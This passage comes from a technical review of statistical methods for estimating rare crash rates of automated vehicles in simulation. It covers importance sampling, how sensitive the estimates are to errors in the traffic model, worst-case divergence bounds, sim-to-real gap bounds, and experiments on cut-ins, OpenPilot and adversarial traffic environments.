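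The less detailed simulators overestimated the overall risk but predicted the most common kind of collision poorly. About 70% of collisions in the detailed simulator happened between 7 and 9 in the evening, when a low sun blinded the camera. Winkelmann and colleagues used the less detailed simulators only to choose a proposal distribution, then ran scenarios drawn from it in the detailed one. This removes the bias relative to the detailed simulator, as long as the proposal gives every kind of crash a reasonable chance of appearing.

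With the proposal from the better of the two cheap simulators, the top of the confidence interval after 495 runs was about 30% below the true rate in the detailed simulator. At run 1,533, an unexpected, heavily weighted collision raised the estimate. In their cost comparison, Winkelmann and colleagues list this method at 137 detailed runs and $3.65 of cloud computing, against $28.54 for importance sampling in the detailed simulator alone. But the unexpected collision came long after run 137, so the saving probably depends on stopping when the interval was too narrow.

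### Why rare crashes are sensitive to the traffic model

If the real mean in the exponential example is 1.1 instead of 1, the real crash rate is e^(−12/1.1), or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, three times the simulated rate of 6.1 × 10⁻⁶. The same 10% error has a much smaller effect on the estimate for a common event. An event with a simulated probability of 5% has a threshold of about 3, and its real probability is only 1.3 times the simulated one.

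For a threshold c and a mean m, the crash rate is γ = e^(−c/m), so ln γ = −c/m. Differentiating with respect to ln m gives c/m, which is ln(1/γ). For small errors, therefore,

relative error in the crash rate ≈ ln(1/γ) × relative error in the mean.

At γ = e⁻¹², the multiplier is 12, so a 1% error in the mean changes the crash rate by about 12%. For a 10% error, the approximation gives an increase of 120%, but the actual increase is about 200%.

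Rarity also increases the speed-up. The table uses a proposal whose mean equals the crash threshold.

| Simulated crash rate per test | Speed-up over crude Monte Carlo | Real rate divided by simulated rate, if the real mean is 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 110 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 163,000 | 10,000 | 3.0 |
| 1 in a million | 54,000 | 3.5 |
| 1 in a billion | 36 million | 6.6 |

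So accelerated testing saves the most work for the crashes whose rate depends most on the traffic model. The multiplier ln(1/γ) applies only to the exponential distribution. For a normal distribution, the same relative error in the standard deviation has roughly 1.5 to 2 times the effect.

### The shape of the tail

Getting the mean right isn't enough. A generalised Pareto distribution has

P(X > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

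where σ sets the scale and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail falls off. As ξ approaches zero, it becomes an exponential distribution. Take ξ = 0.1 and σ = 0.9, which keeps the mean at 1. The probability of exceeding 12 is then (7/3)⁻¹⁰, or about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is 34 times the exponential figure.

The two curves look similar over ordinary driving. At any value of x, they differ by less than 2.5 percentage points in the share of cut-ins below x. Zhao and colleagues faced this kind of choice with their lane-change data.

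### Parameter error and error of form

A tester who has the wrong mean for a distribution that really is exponential has made a parameter error, which more data will shrink. Fitting an exponential curve to a distribution that isn't exponential is an error of form. More data will then bring the fit closer to the best exponential curve, but that curve may still be badly wrong in the tail.

Parameter error depends on the number of recorded cut-ins, k. Their average has a relative standard error of 1/√k, which gives the estimated crash rate a relative error of about 12/√k. Reaching 20% precision at 80% confidence takes about 5,900 recorded cut-ins. The simulations reach that precision after 660 tests, so the number of recordings limits the precision of the estimate.

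Confidence intervals in this field often leave out parameter error. In *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019) split the variance of a simulated crash rate into variance from fitting the traffic model to limited data and variance from the simulations. They then took a problem with a known answer, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 5, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. They estimated the mean and standard deviation from a set of records, used 10,000 importance-sampling draws, and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value.

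| Records used to fit the model | Intervals containing the truth, simulation error only | Intervals containing the truth, both errors | Average width with both errors, divided by the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 94% | 46 |
| 1,000 | 6% | 94% | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 19% | 95% | 0.8 |

The usual interval for the crash rate accounts only for the limited number of simulations, and even with 10,000 records it missed the true value four times out of five. A lane-change test used 100,000 simulations, with exponential curves fitted to 12,304 recorded cut-ins at around 30 metres per second. Including the error in the fitted parameters raised the upper limit on the crash rate by a factor of about 1.5. With more simulations, the simulation-only interval kept shrinking, while the interval that included parameter error settled at a fixed width.

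These wider intervals still assume that the chosen form is right. Some extrapolation beyond the recorded cut-ins is unavoidable. If inverse time to collision were exponential, 12,304 recordings would have only about a 7% chance of including a value above 12, so replaying them instead of fitting a curve would nearly always give a crash rate of zero.

How much the missing extremes matter depends on how crashes come about. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) studies the probability that a sum of many independent random amounts exceeds a high level. When the amounts have a light-tailed distribution, such as the exponential, the sum usually exceeds the level because many of them are slightly large, so cutting off the extreme tail of each one changes the probability little. When the distribution is heavy-tailed, such as the Pareto, the usual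 cause is a single huge amount, so cutting off the tail removes nearly all of the probability. The paper covers sums in general, not driving, but a crash that follows one violent cut-in looks more like the heavy-tailed case than a crash that builds up from many small delays.

In their experiments with heavy tails, resampling the data gave intervals that were far too narrow, even when the number of data points approached 1/γ. Fitting a generalised Pareto curve to the largest values helped somewhat but added bias, because the real tail didn't follow that curve exactly. The estimated tail shape was at least a useful warning of when the intervals would be too narrow.

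A more flexible curve replaces some of the error from assuming the wrong form with error in the fitted parameters, which can also be large. With 12,304 recordings, the fitted shape parameter ξ has a standard error of about 0.009. A true ξ of 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from zero, but it would nearly triple the crash rate in the running example.

### Small errors in driver behaviour

In continuous traffic, errors also build up over time. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) first built simulated drivers directly from how often recorded drivers took each action in each situation. Each action had a realistic probability, but the resulting traffic drifted away from real speeds. The Hellinger distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.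 Between the simulated and recorded speeds it was 0.79, and adjusting the action probabilities so that the long-run speeds matched reduced it to 0.15.

They then ran the same simple automated car through 5 million 400-metre tests on each of two simulated highways. On their own highway it crashed 276 times, or 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ per test. On the other, which used the traffic simulator SUMO and a standard driver model calibrated to the same Michigan recordings, it never crashed. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because the 95% upper limit on the crash rate in SUMO is 6 × 10⁻⁷ per test, about 90 times lower than the rate on the first highway.

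Yan, Feng and colleagues attribute SUMO's zero crash rate to its driver models, which were designed to avoid accidents. This convincingly explains why SUMO's rate is too low, but it doesn't show that the higher rate is right. One crash per 4,500 miles is over a hundred times the human rate of police-reported crashes, although a car with such simple driving rules may well crash that often. The experiment had no real-world crash rate for comparison.

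### The worst case under a divergence bound

If nobody knows how the traffic model is wrong, the tester can look for the highest crash rate possible if the model is nearly right. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (2013) describes this approach, which finds the worst result among all distributions within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model. Here the divergence is an average over real traffic, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

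For a single event such as a crash, the answer comes from one equation, which appears in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026). If the model gives a crash rate of γ and the divergence is at most ρ, the worst possible rate is the largest q for which

q ln(q/γ) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − γ)] ≤ ρ.

If the simulated crash rate γ is 10⁻⁶ and the bound ρ on simulator error is 10⁻⁴ nats, the worst-case real crash rate q is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, or 38 times the simulated rate. Under the same bound, an event with a simulated probability of 5% has a real probability of at most 5.3%. For a simulated crash rate of one in a billion, the worst case is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 12,000 times the estimate.

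A 1.4% error in the mean of an exponential distribution produces a divergence of about 10⁻⁴ nats and would raise a one-in-a-million crash rate by only about 20%. The worst case for the same divergence makes each crash scenario 38 times as likely, because it puts the entire discrepancy into crashes and leaves everything else almost unchanged. Ordinary driving data would hardly reveal this error. In 30,000 recorded cut-ins, there would be about one crash on average in the worst case, compared with 0.03 if the simulator were correct. To guarantee that the real rate is no more than double a simulated rate of 10⁻⁶, the tester would need a divergence below about 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

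A real simulator is unlikely to be wrong in the most damaging way possible, so the factor of 38 is an upper limit, not a forecast. The factor also depends on the measure of divergence. The same paper shows that Kullback–Leibler bounds let the probability of rare events grow much more than Cressie–Read divergences of order above 1 do. With the order-2 version, which is half the chi-squared divergence, a bound of 10⁻⁴ gives a worst case of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) uses Rényi divergences, a related family, to let the analyst specify what kind of change in the tail to allow. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) uses the same family to find worst-case tails around a fitted extreme-value curve.

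Testers would also struggle to find the right value of ρ. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of simulated traffic from real traffic, but only for one quantity at a time, such as speed or the distance between vehicles. The bound requires the divergence between complete scenarios, which is at least as large as the divergence for any single quantity and may be far larger.

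For some simulators, ρ has no finite value. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that the divergence is infinite if the real distribution gives any probability to something that has zero probability in the model. Real drivers sometimes brake harder than Feng and colleagues' simulated traffic allows, so no bound with a finite ρ can cover the difference.

### Reweighting stored simulations

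Some errors in the traffic model are cheap to investigate, because the tester can keep the simulations and change only the weights. If f′ is a different traffic model and the stored scenarios came from the proposal g, the crash rate under f′ is approximately

(1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) f′(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ).

Huang, Arief and colleagues used this to calculate their wider intervals. They repeatedly refitted the traffic model to resampled data and reweighted the same simulations each time, so they needed no extra runs. In the exponential example, 660 stored tests from a proposal with mean 12 work equally well for a traffic mean of 1 or 1.1.

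The proposal has to cover the new traffic model as well as the old one. 660 crude Monte Carlo runs would almost certainly contain no crashes, so reweighting them could not give a crash rate. Simulations without motorcycles also cannot give the crash rate for traffic that has them. Even when g is positive everywhere, the weights may grow without limit. Reweighting the stored exponential draws to the generalised Pareto curve has this problem, and in theory it makes the variance infinite. In practice the weights start to grow only when x passes 123, ten times the crash threshold, so the 660 tests would still give a fair estimate.

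Reweighting is harder for continuous traffic because a new driver model changes the probability of every action. Suppose the ratio f′/f typically differs from 1 by 10% for each of the 600 actions in a minute of Feng and colleagues' traffic. If those differences are unrelated to whether the car crashes, they multiply the second moment by about 1.01⁶⁰⁰, or 390. The tester would then need several hundred times as many stored runs for the same precision.

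Errors in the simulated sensors or vehicle dynamics usually change I(x), the result of a scenario, rather than how often the scenario occurs. Suppose the real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones, so the real car crashes whenever x exceeds 10.8, while the simulated car crashes only when x exceeds 12. The real crash rate is then 3.3 times the simulated rate. The stored results list every cut-in between 10.8 and 12 as safe, so those runs add zero to the estimate whatever their weight. The tester has to correct the simulated brakes and run the scenarios again.

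The tester can correct for a simulator error by reweighting stored results if the simulator drew the uncertain quantity at random and recorded it. For example, if each run has its own road friction, the tester can reweight the runs to represent a world where slippery roads are more common. This works only for errors that the builders thought to include as random variables. Reweighting can't account for a camera fault that the simulator doesn't contain, because the fault never appears in the stored results.

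### Robust importance sampling

Importance sampling can also estimate a worst-case crash rate directly. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, consider every distribution within a Wasserstein distance δ of the model. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square shift in scenarios that turns one distribution into the other.

The worst case then has a simple form. It equals the probability, under the original model, of an enlarged failure region that also includes every scenario within some distance u of a crash. If d is a scenario's distance from the failure region, u is the value at which

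E[d²; d ≤ u] = δ²,

where the average counts only scenarios with d ≤ u. The worst-case world uses up the whole allowance by turning the closest near misses into crashes. Ahn and colleagues draw scenarios near the enlarged region, use them to find u, and use the same draws again to estimate the probability. In a two-variable example with a worst-case probability of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, this reduced the variance by a factor of about 220,000 compared with crude Monte Carlo. Allowing for the longer computing time, it was about 25,000 times as efficient.

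For the exponential example with δ = 0.01, the same formula gives u ≈ 2.1. In the worst case, every cut-in above 9.9 then counts as a crash, and the crash rate is about eight times the simulated rate. A 0.7% error in the mean moves the distribution by the same distance but raises the crash rate by only 9%.

Unlike a Kullback–Leibler bound, a Wasserstein bound can include scenarios that never occur in the model. However, the analyst still has to choose δ and decide how many metres of gap count as one metre per second of closing speed. Ahn and colleagues also prove that as crashes become rarer in the model, the worst-case crash rate falls no faster than about δ²/r², where r is the distance from typical conditions to the nearest crash. For very rare crashes, the worst-case rate therefore depends mostly on δ.

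Their efficiency results assume that the scenario variables follow a normal distribution and that the failure region is convex, so any scenario on a straight line between two crashes is also a crash. The second assumption fails if a car crashes in very violent and very gentle cut-ins but not in ordinary ones.

Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2020) also assume convexity in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*. They study simulators that solve physical equations approximately on a grid and so misplace the boundary between safety and failure. They prove that the resulting error in the failure probability is at most a constant times the numerical error times a first-order estimate of that probability. The first-order estimate replaces the curved boundary with a flat one at the most likely failure point. If this estimate is close to the true probability, halving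 the numerical error halves the bound on the relative error.

That guarantee is much better than a divergence bound because it limits the error in proportion to the crash rate. It requires knowing how large the numerical error can be in any scenario. A driving simulator's builders can estimate the error from the time step by shortening it, but they have no similar way to estimate the effect of a missing sun-glare model.

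### Simulation-gap bounds

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap between a simple motion model and real robots, using small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot. They started the model and the robot in the same state, gave both the same command, and measured how far apart they were one time step later. They took the largest difference in N random comparisons as an upper bound on the gap. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a further comparison from the same distribution exceeds this bound with probability at most ε.

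About 300 comparisons without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a bound on the simulator's error holds at least 99% of the time. But at ten steps a second, a bound that holds 99% of the time could fail six times a minute. Showing that it fails no more than once in a million steps takes about 3 million comparisons, again without a failure. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the number of miles a car must drive without a death has the same form, so in both cases it takes a very large number of tests to show that failures are rare.

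Akella and colleagues then added random disturbances of up to that size to the model and tested their controllers in simulation. The controllers later worked on the real robots without retuning. This is encouraging for navigation around obstacles, but it gives little evidence about failures that occur once in a million runs. The guarantee also covers only the conditions from which the team drew its comparisons.

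A single number has to be large enough for the worst conditions. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replaced it with a simulation-gap function, which gives a separate bound for each state and command. They measured the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, which they treated as deterministic. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, used a neural network for the function. The same team as in 2024 then allowed for randomness in the simulator, as Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) describe in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*. If f̂ᵢ is the next value of the i-th state variable in the detailed simulator and fᵢ the value in the mathematical model, the gap function Δᵢ has to satisfy

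|E[f̂ᵢ(x, u, w)] − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ Δᵢ(x, u),

where x is now the state, u the command and w the random disturbance.

To find Δᵢ, they sample a grid of states and run the detailed simulator 1,000 times for each state and command. They average the results, then fit a function that exceeds every observed difference by a safety margin. They add a further allowance for the states between grid points.

A simulated wheeled robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs with a controller based on the earlier deterministic gap function, and in none of 1,000 runs with the stochastic version. The new controller's 95.95% guarantee is a lower limit on the probability that the gap function is valid, so it doesn't mean that 4% of runs end in a collision. Zero collisions in 1,000 runs shows only that the collision rate is probably below 0.3%.

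The method's assumptions would be hard to meet for a car in traffic. The set of commands must be finite, the random variation must have a known limit, and a small change in the state must produce only a small change in what happens next. A camera that stops detecting a pedestrian when the sun drops by one degree violates the last assumption. The bound also applies only to the average next state, so a severe fault that occurs once in 10,000 steps barely affects that average. The bound can also be very loose. In the robot experiment, the bound on position was about eleven times the distance the robot could travel in one step.

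Sangeerth and colleagues (2026) compare two simulators, so their result carries over to a real robot only if the more detailed one closely matches reality. They assume it does, and plan to measure the gap with real-world data in future work.

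## Simulation experiments on single manoeuvres and complete driving systems

Researchers first applied importance sampling for automated cars to a single manoeuvre, a slower car cutting in ahead, and later to complete driving systems that work from simulated camera images. For cut-ins, it reduced the number of simulations needed to estimate a crash rate by a factor of several thousand. The reduction was much smaller for the first camera-driven car.

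### Cut-ins in front of a simple automated car

Zhao and colleagues believed they were the first to use importance sampling with the cross-entropy method to create tests for automated vehicles. In an earlier paper on importance sampling, they had tuned the tests by hand. Of the 403,581 recorded lane changes, they kept about 174,000 in which the gap was closing and used three random variables to describe each one, namely the speed of the car cutting in, the gap and the time to collision. They took the speed directly from the recordings. They fitted a Pareto distribution to the reciprocal of the gap, and an exponential distribution with a speed-dependent mean to the reciprocal of the time to collision. These fits rely on recorded gaps with errors of about 5% at 45 metres and 10% at 90 metres.

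The simulation models the vehicle under test with a few equations. Cruise control keeps a set time gap behind the car ahead, and emergency braking takes over when the time to collision falls below a threshold that depends on speed.

Zhao and colleagues estimated how often a cut-in leads to a conflict, a crash or a moderate-to-fatal injury. In a conflict, the vehicle under test comes within 30 feet of the rear of the other car. In a crash, the gap reaches zero. For injuries, they used a formula that converts the closing speed at impact into the probability of injury. They ran each estimate until the half-width of its 80% confidence interval fell below 20% of the estimate.

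| Event | Miles of natural driving needed | Simulated miles needed | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

For conflicts, importance sampling reduces the number of simulations by a factor of only 16, from 5,900 to 364, and the rest of the speedup comes from skipping the miles between cut-ins. This split doesn't apply to crashes, which are so much rarer that importance sampling can give a far larger speedup. The 5,900 simulations imply that about 0.7% of cut-ins lead to a conflict. For crashes, the 47.1 million miles correspond to about 6.2 million cut-ins, which implies about 6.7 crashes per million cut-ins.

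The search also found different proposals for conflicts and crashes. For conflicts, it made short gaps more common and left the time to collision almost unchanged. For crashes, it mainly changed the time to collision, because the emergency braking responds to that variable.

### A closer fit to the same lane changes

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario*, pointed out that fitting any single curve, such as the exponential that Zhao and colleagues chose for time to collision, can leave large errors in the tail, where the crashes are, because ordinary driving supplies nearly all the data and dominates the fit. They kept the same lane changes and the same kind of cruise-control and braking model, but fitted the bulk and the tail of each variable separately, which raised the number of fitted parameters from 4 to 18.

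In the longer version of this work, Huang and colleagues counted simulations instead of miles, which isolates the gain from importance sampling. A crash estimate took 12,320 simulations with a single-curve proposal and 7,840 with a piecewise one, compared with 55 million for crude Monte Carlo. These are speed-ups of about 4,500 and 7,000 times. Finding the proposals took another 30,000 and 24,000 simulations, which reduces the overall speed-ups to about 1,300 and 1,700 times.

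Huang and colleagues did not run the 55 million simulations but calculated that number by putting their own estimated crash rate, 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ per cut-in, into the crude Monte Carlo formula. If importance sampling had missed a failure region, the estimated crash rate would have been too low and the calculated number of crude simulations too high, overstating the speed-up. A missed region seems unlikely with three variables and a simple braking rule, but it is a more serious concern for a complete driving system.

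The new crash rate is also about nine times lower than the 6.7 per million that the 2016 figures imply. The new curves could explain the difference, since a small change in the tail has a large effect on rare crashes, but so could different vehicle settings. Either way, a modelling choice changed the result ninefold, while the confidence intervals allowed for errors of about 20% in the first study and 5% in the second.

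### A car that steers from camera images

O'Kelly and colleagues wanted to test a driving system as a whole, because faults often arise where its components interact. They modelled a stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, from survey records and satellite images, and tested the vehicle on about two kilometres of it with five background vehicles. One version of the vehicle used simulated lidar to drive. In the other, a neural network steered from rendered camera images, while lidar controlled the throttle.

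The simulation has more than 400 random variables, compared with three for a cut-in. Some are the starting positions, angles and speeds of the vehicles. The other 404 are weights in the last layer of the neural network that controls the background vehicles, so these vehicles drive slightly differently in each run.

With that many variables, likelihood ratios easily become unstable. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore restricted the proposal distribution so that the average value of a driver weight could move by no more than 0.01. This also kept the simulated drivers behaving in a reasonably human way. Within these limits, the search found proposals that boxed in the vehicle under test and made the cars behind it about 20% faster.

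They estimated the rate of dangerous runs, which is not quite a crash rate. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision, measured from the centre of the vehicle under test, fell below a threshold of between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds. Their published videos include a crash in which this time never fell below 0.56 seconds, which wouldn't count at any of these thresholds, and a near miss at 0.23 seconds, which would count at 0.25. Sideswipes produce especially low values, so they make up many of the dangerous runs.

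O'Kelly and colleagues compared importance sampling with crude Monte Carlo on the lidar-driven car, using a larger crude Monte Carlo sample as the reference. The table gives dangerous runs per million, with standard errors.

| Threshold (seconds) | Crude, 1.3 million runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs | Crude, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
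| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

They report a variance 2 to 16 times lower than crude Monte Carlo's, depending on the threshold and the search settings. In these results, the reduction is about fourfold at most, and there is none at the 0.20-second threshold. The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs used in the search (100 rounds of 5,000). If they had added those runs to crude Monte Carlo, it would have given the more precise estimate of the two at all four thresholds.

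The search was much shorter for the camera-driven car because the settings tuned on the lidar-driven car also worked for it. After 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, the proposal produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as crude Monte Carlo. This result accounts for most of the headline range of 2 to 20.

However, importance sampling gave lower estimates than crude Monte Carlo at all four thresholds, by factors of 1.5 to 2.3. At 0.24 seconds, it gave 190 ± 31 dangerous runs per million, compared with 432 ± 90 for crude Monte Carlo, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. A proposal that undersamples some kinds of dangerous run would produce this pattern, but so could chance, since all four thresholds were applied to the same runs. A long reference run would help to show which explanation is right, but camera runs take 15 times as long and O'Kelly and colleagues did not report one.

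### OpenPilot

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance system for highways. By 2019 it was in use on more than 4,500 cars and had covered over 10 million miles under human supervision. Norden and colleagues adapted its perception, planning and control software to run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and fed it rendered camera images.

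Each run lasted up to 10 seconds on a one-kilometre stretch of highway, again with five background vehicles. The 426 random variables were the 404 driver weights from the earlier study, the starting positions and speeds, and four weather settings. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision dropped below 0.1 seconds, whether or not the cars touched.

About one run in 10,000 failed. Each run covers about 200 metres (10 seconds at roughly 20 metres per second), so Norden and colleagues convert this failure rate to one failure per 1,250 miles. In doing so, they treat highway driving as a long series of such runs, each with six vehicles starting on the same 500 metres of road.

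The simulated car had no radar because CARLA had no radar model at the time. Most real cars with OpenPilot use radar to help detect the vehicle ahead, and Norden and colleagues acknowledge that it might have prevented some of the crashes. The simulation also had no human driver to take over. Both omissions probably make the simulated failure rate higher than that of a supervised car on the road.

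Norden and colleagues drew the weather from simple formulas, which produce rain in about 42% of runs and make the sun equally likely to be at any height between the horizon and directly overhead. Few highways have these conditions, but a tester could reweight the stored runs to match local records.

The failures fell into four groups, by weather (direct sun or rain) and closing speed (low or high). In rain, OpenPilot sometimes misjudged the lane boundaries. In one of the direct-sun crashes, glare blinded the camera. The perception software correctly attached a large uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but its best estimate of that position also moved forward. The planning software relied on the best estimate without allowing enough for the uncertainty, so OpenPilot accelerated into the car ahead. Testing the whole system exposed a problem that separate tests of each component could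 easily have missed, because neither failed completely.

Norden and colleagues first searched for these failures with multilevel splitting, starting from 450 runs. The method's variance was up to 10 times lower than that of crude Monte Carlo with the same number of simulations, but crude Monte Carlo did better for events more common than one in 1,000.

They then trained a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, on the failures from splitting and used it as the proposal for importance sampling. This produced about 1,000 times as many failures as crude Monte Carlo but reduced the variance by a factor of only about 100, because some of the extra failures had little weight. The variance comparison is fair because crude Monte Carlo got extra runs to match those used by splitting. However, if splitting misses a type of failure, the flow has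 no examples of it to learn from.

### Why the speed-ups differ

Even with crude Monte Carlo as the baseline throughout, the gains range from about 2 to 7,000.

| Test | Random variables | Probability of the event per run | Gain over crude Monte Carlo | Search runs included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in conflicts (Zhao and colleagues) | 3 | 0.7% | 16 | No |
| Cut-in crashes (Huang and colleagues) | 3 | 0.00007% | 7,000 | No |
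| Lidar-driven car (O'Kelly and colleagues) | Over 400 | 0.001% to 0.2% | 2 to 16 | No |
| OpenPilot, splitting (Norden and colleagues) | 426 | 0.01% | Up to 10 | Yes |
| OpenPilot, learned proposal (Norden and colleagues) | 426 | 0.01% | About 100 | Yes |

Rarity explains most of the difference between the two cut-in results. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) analyses a relative of splitting that replaces the hard thresholds with gradual ones. It derives a gain over crude Monte Carlo proportional to 1/(p(ln p)²), where p is the probability of the event, so an event with a probability of 10⁻⁶ offers about 44 times the gain of one with a probability of 10⁻⁴.

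The gain for the lidar-driven car was probably small because the search had more than 400 variables, so O'Kelly and colleagues had to keep the proposal close to ordinary traffic. The cut-in search had only three variables and could move the proposal a long way towards dangerous cut-ins. Rarity can't explain the small gain, since the lidar-driven car's rarest event was hundreds of times less likely than a cut-in conflict.

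Two experiments by Sinha and colleagues suggest that the shape of the failure region also matters. One was a rocket landing in gusty wind, with 100 random variables and a failure probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. The other was a simulated racing car that drove from images on a randomly generated track, with 24 variables and almost the same failure probability. Their method reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 108 for the rocket but only about 5 for the racing car, even though the car had fewer variables. Ordinary splitting reduced the error by a factor of 34 for the rocket but improved it by only 6% for the car.

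The experiments don't isolate the cause. One handicap was that the racing simulator couldn't supply the slope of the danger score, which the method uses to decide where to search next, so a surrogate model approximated it. In a third experiment, a toy task in which a car has to climb a hill, the failure region was thin and irregular, and splitting had more than twice the error of crude Monte Carlo.

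For testers of a complete driving system, the hundredfold gain on OpenPilot is therefore a better guide to what to expect than the thousandfold gains in the cut-in studies, but it came from one system on one stretch of road.

### What a match with crude Monte Carlo can check

Zhao and colleagues ran crude Monte Carlo alongside importance sampling, and the two conflict rates converged. This is a useful test of the estimator, because a mistake in the weights or a large missed failure region would have made the rates differ.

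The test gets weaker as events get rarer. The crude reference for OpenPilot had about 160,000 runs, which at one failure in 10,000 means only about 16 failures. A type of failure that made up a tenth of these would have appeared once or twice, too few times for anyone to notice if the accelerated method had missed it.

Even perfect agreement between the two methods would not show that their results hold on real roads, because both use the same simulator. Norden and colleagues note that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic rendering or models of human behaviour.

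O'Kelly and colleagues argue that the search is still useful when the base distribution is wrong, because it finds dangerous scenarios efficiently. This seems right, since Comma AI could have fixed how OpenPilot's planner handled uncertainty without knowing how often the flaw would cause a crash.

Comparing two systems in the same simulator also requires less simulator accuracy than measuring a real crash rate. Sinha and colleagues tested two image-driven racing programs with almost identical average scores, 903 and 899, and found that one was about 2.6 times as likely to get an extremely low score. Simulator errors may partly cancel in such a comparison if they affect both systems similarly. They wouldn't cancel if, for example, the simulated sun glare was unrealistic and only one system had trouble with glare.

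### Later tests of complete systems

Tests of newer driving software do not always estimate the probability of failure. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of six driving programs in CARLA, using scenarios that include cut-ins. One program drives directly from camera images, and another combines vision with a large language model. The results are failure scores out of five, which can show a developer what a program handles badly. They can't be used to estimate a crash rate, because the researchers designed the scenarios to stress the programs rather than sampling them from ordinary traffic.

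Other researchers do estimate crash rates, and over longer drives. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 simulated test drives with Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system. The simulator gave the planning software the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so perception errors could not cause crashes. The simulated vehicle still crashed 4.16 × 10⁻³ times per mile, or once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* reports 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile for Autoware.Universe, or one every 330 miles, in its October 2026 results.

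At one crash every 240 miles, crude Monte Carlo would need only about 23,000 miles to estimate the crash rate to within 20% at 95% confidence. Acceleration becomes more valuable as the driving software improves and crashes get rarer.

The cut-in and highway studies extrapolated from recordings of everyday driving, which contain very few or no crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* instead adds human errors to the background traffic and adjusts their probabilities until each type of crash occurs about as often in simulation as in real crash statistics.

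## Simulation experiments in continuous multi-vehicle traffic

Most of the experiments on cut-ins and highway driving lasted only a few seconds, but a car in traffic interacts with many other vehicles for miles at a time. Importance sampling works poorly on such long drives because the weights degenerate when the tester alters hundreds of choices.

In 2021, Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving almost all of the simulated traffic unchanged. Their "naturalistic and adversarial driving environment" alters one background vehicle at a time, and only at moments when that vehicle could cause a crash. Altering one vehicle at a time is suitable because few crashes involve many vehicles. In 2018, about 91.5% of fatal injuries in US motor vehicle crashes came from crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

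### How the environment chooses a vehicle and a manoeuvre

The starting point is Feng and colleagues' simulated highway, where each background vehicle draws one of 33 actions every second. Let s be the current positions and speeds of all the vehicles. At each simulated second, the program takes these steps:

1. For each manoeuvre u that a nearby vehicle could make, multiply its natural frequency P(u|s) by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the vehicle under test. The product is the manoeuvre's criticality, V(u|s).
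2. Add up the criticalities of each vehicle's manoeuvres to get that vehicle's total, C. If the highest total exceeds a threshold, which can be zero, the moment is critical and the program alters the vehicle with that total.
3. Draw that vehicle's manoeuvre from the defensive mixture q(u|s) = εP(u|s) + (1 − ε)V(u|s)/C, where ε is the share of natural behaviour.
4. Let every other vehicle draw from its natural frequencies. If the moment isn't critical, all vehicles do this.
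5. Multiply the weight of the test by P(u|s)/q(u|s) for the altered vehicle.

The estimated crash rate is the total weight of the tests that end in a crash, divided by the number of tests.

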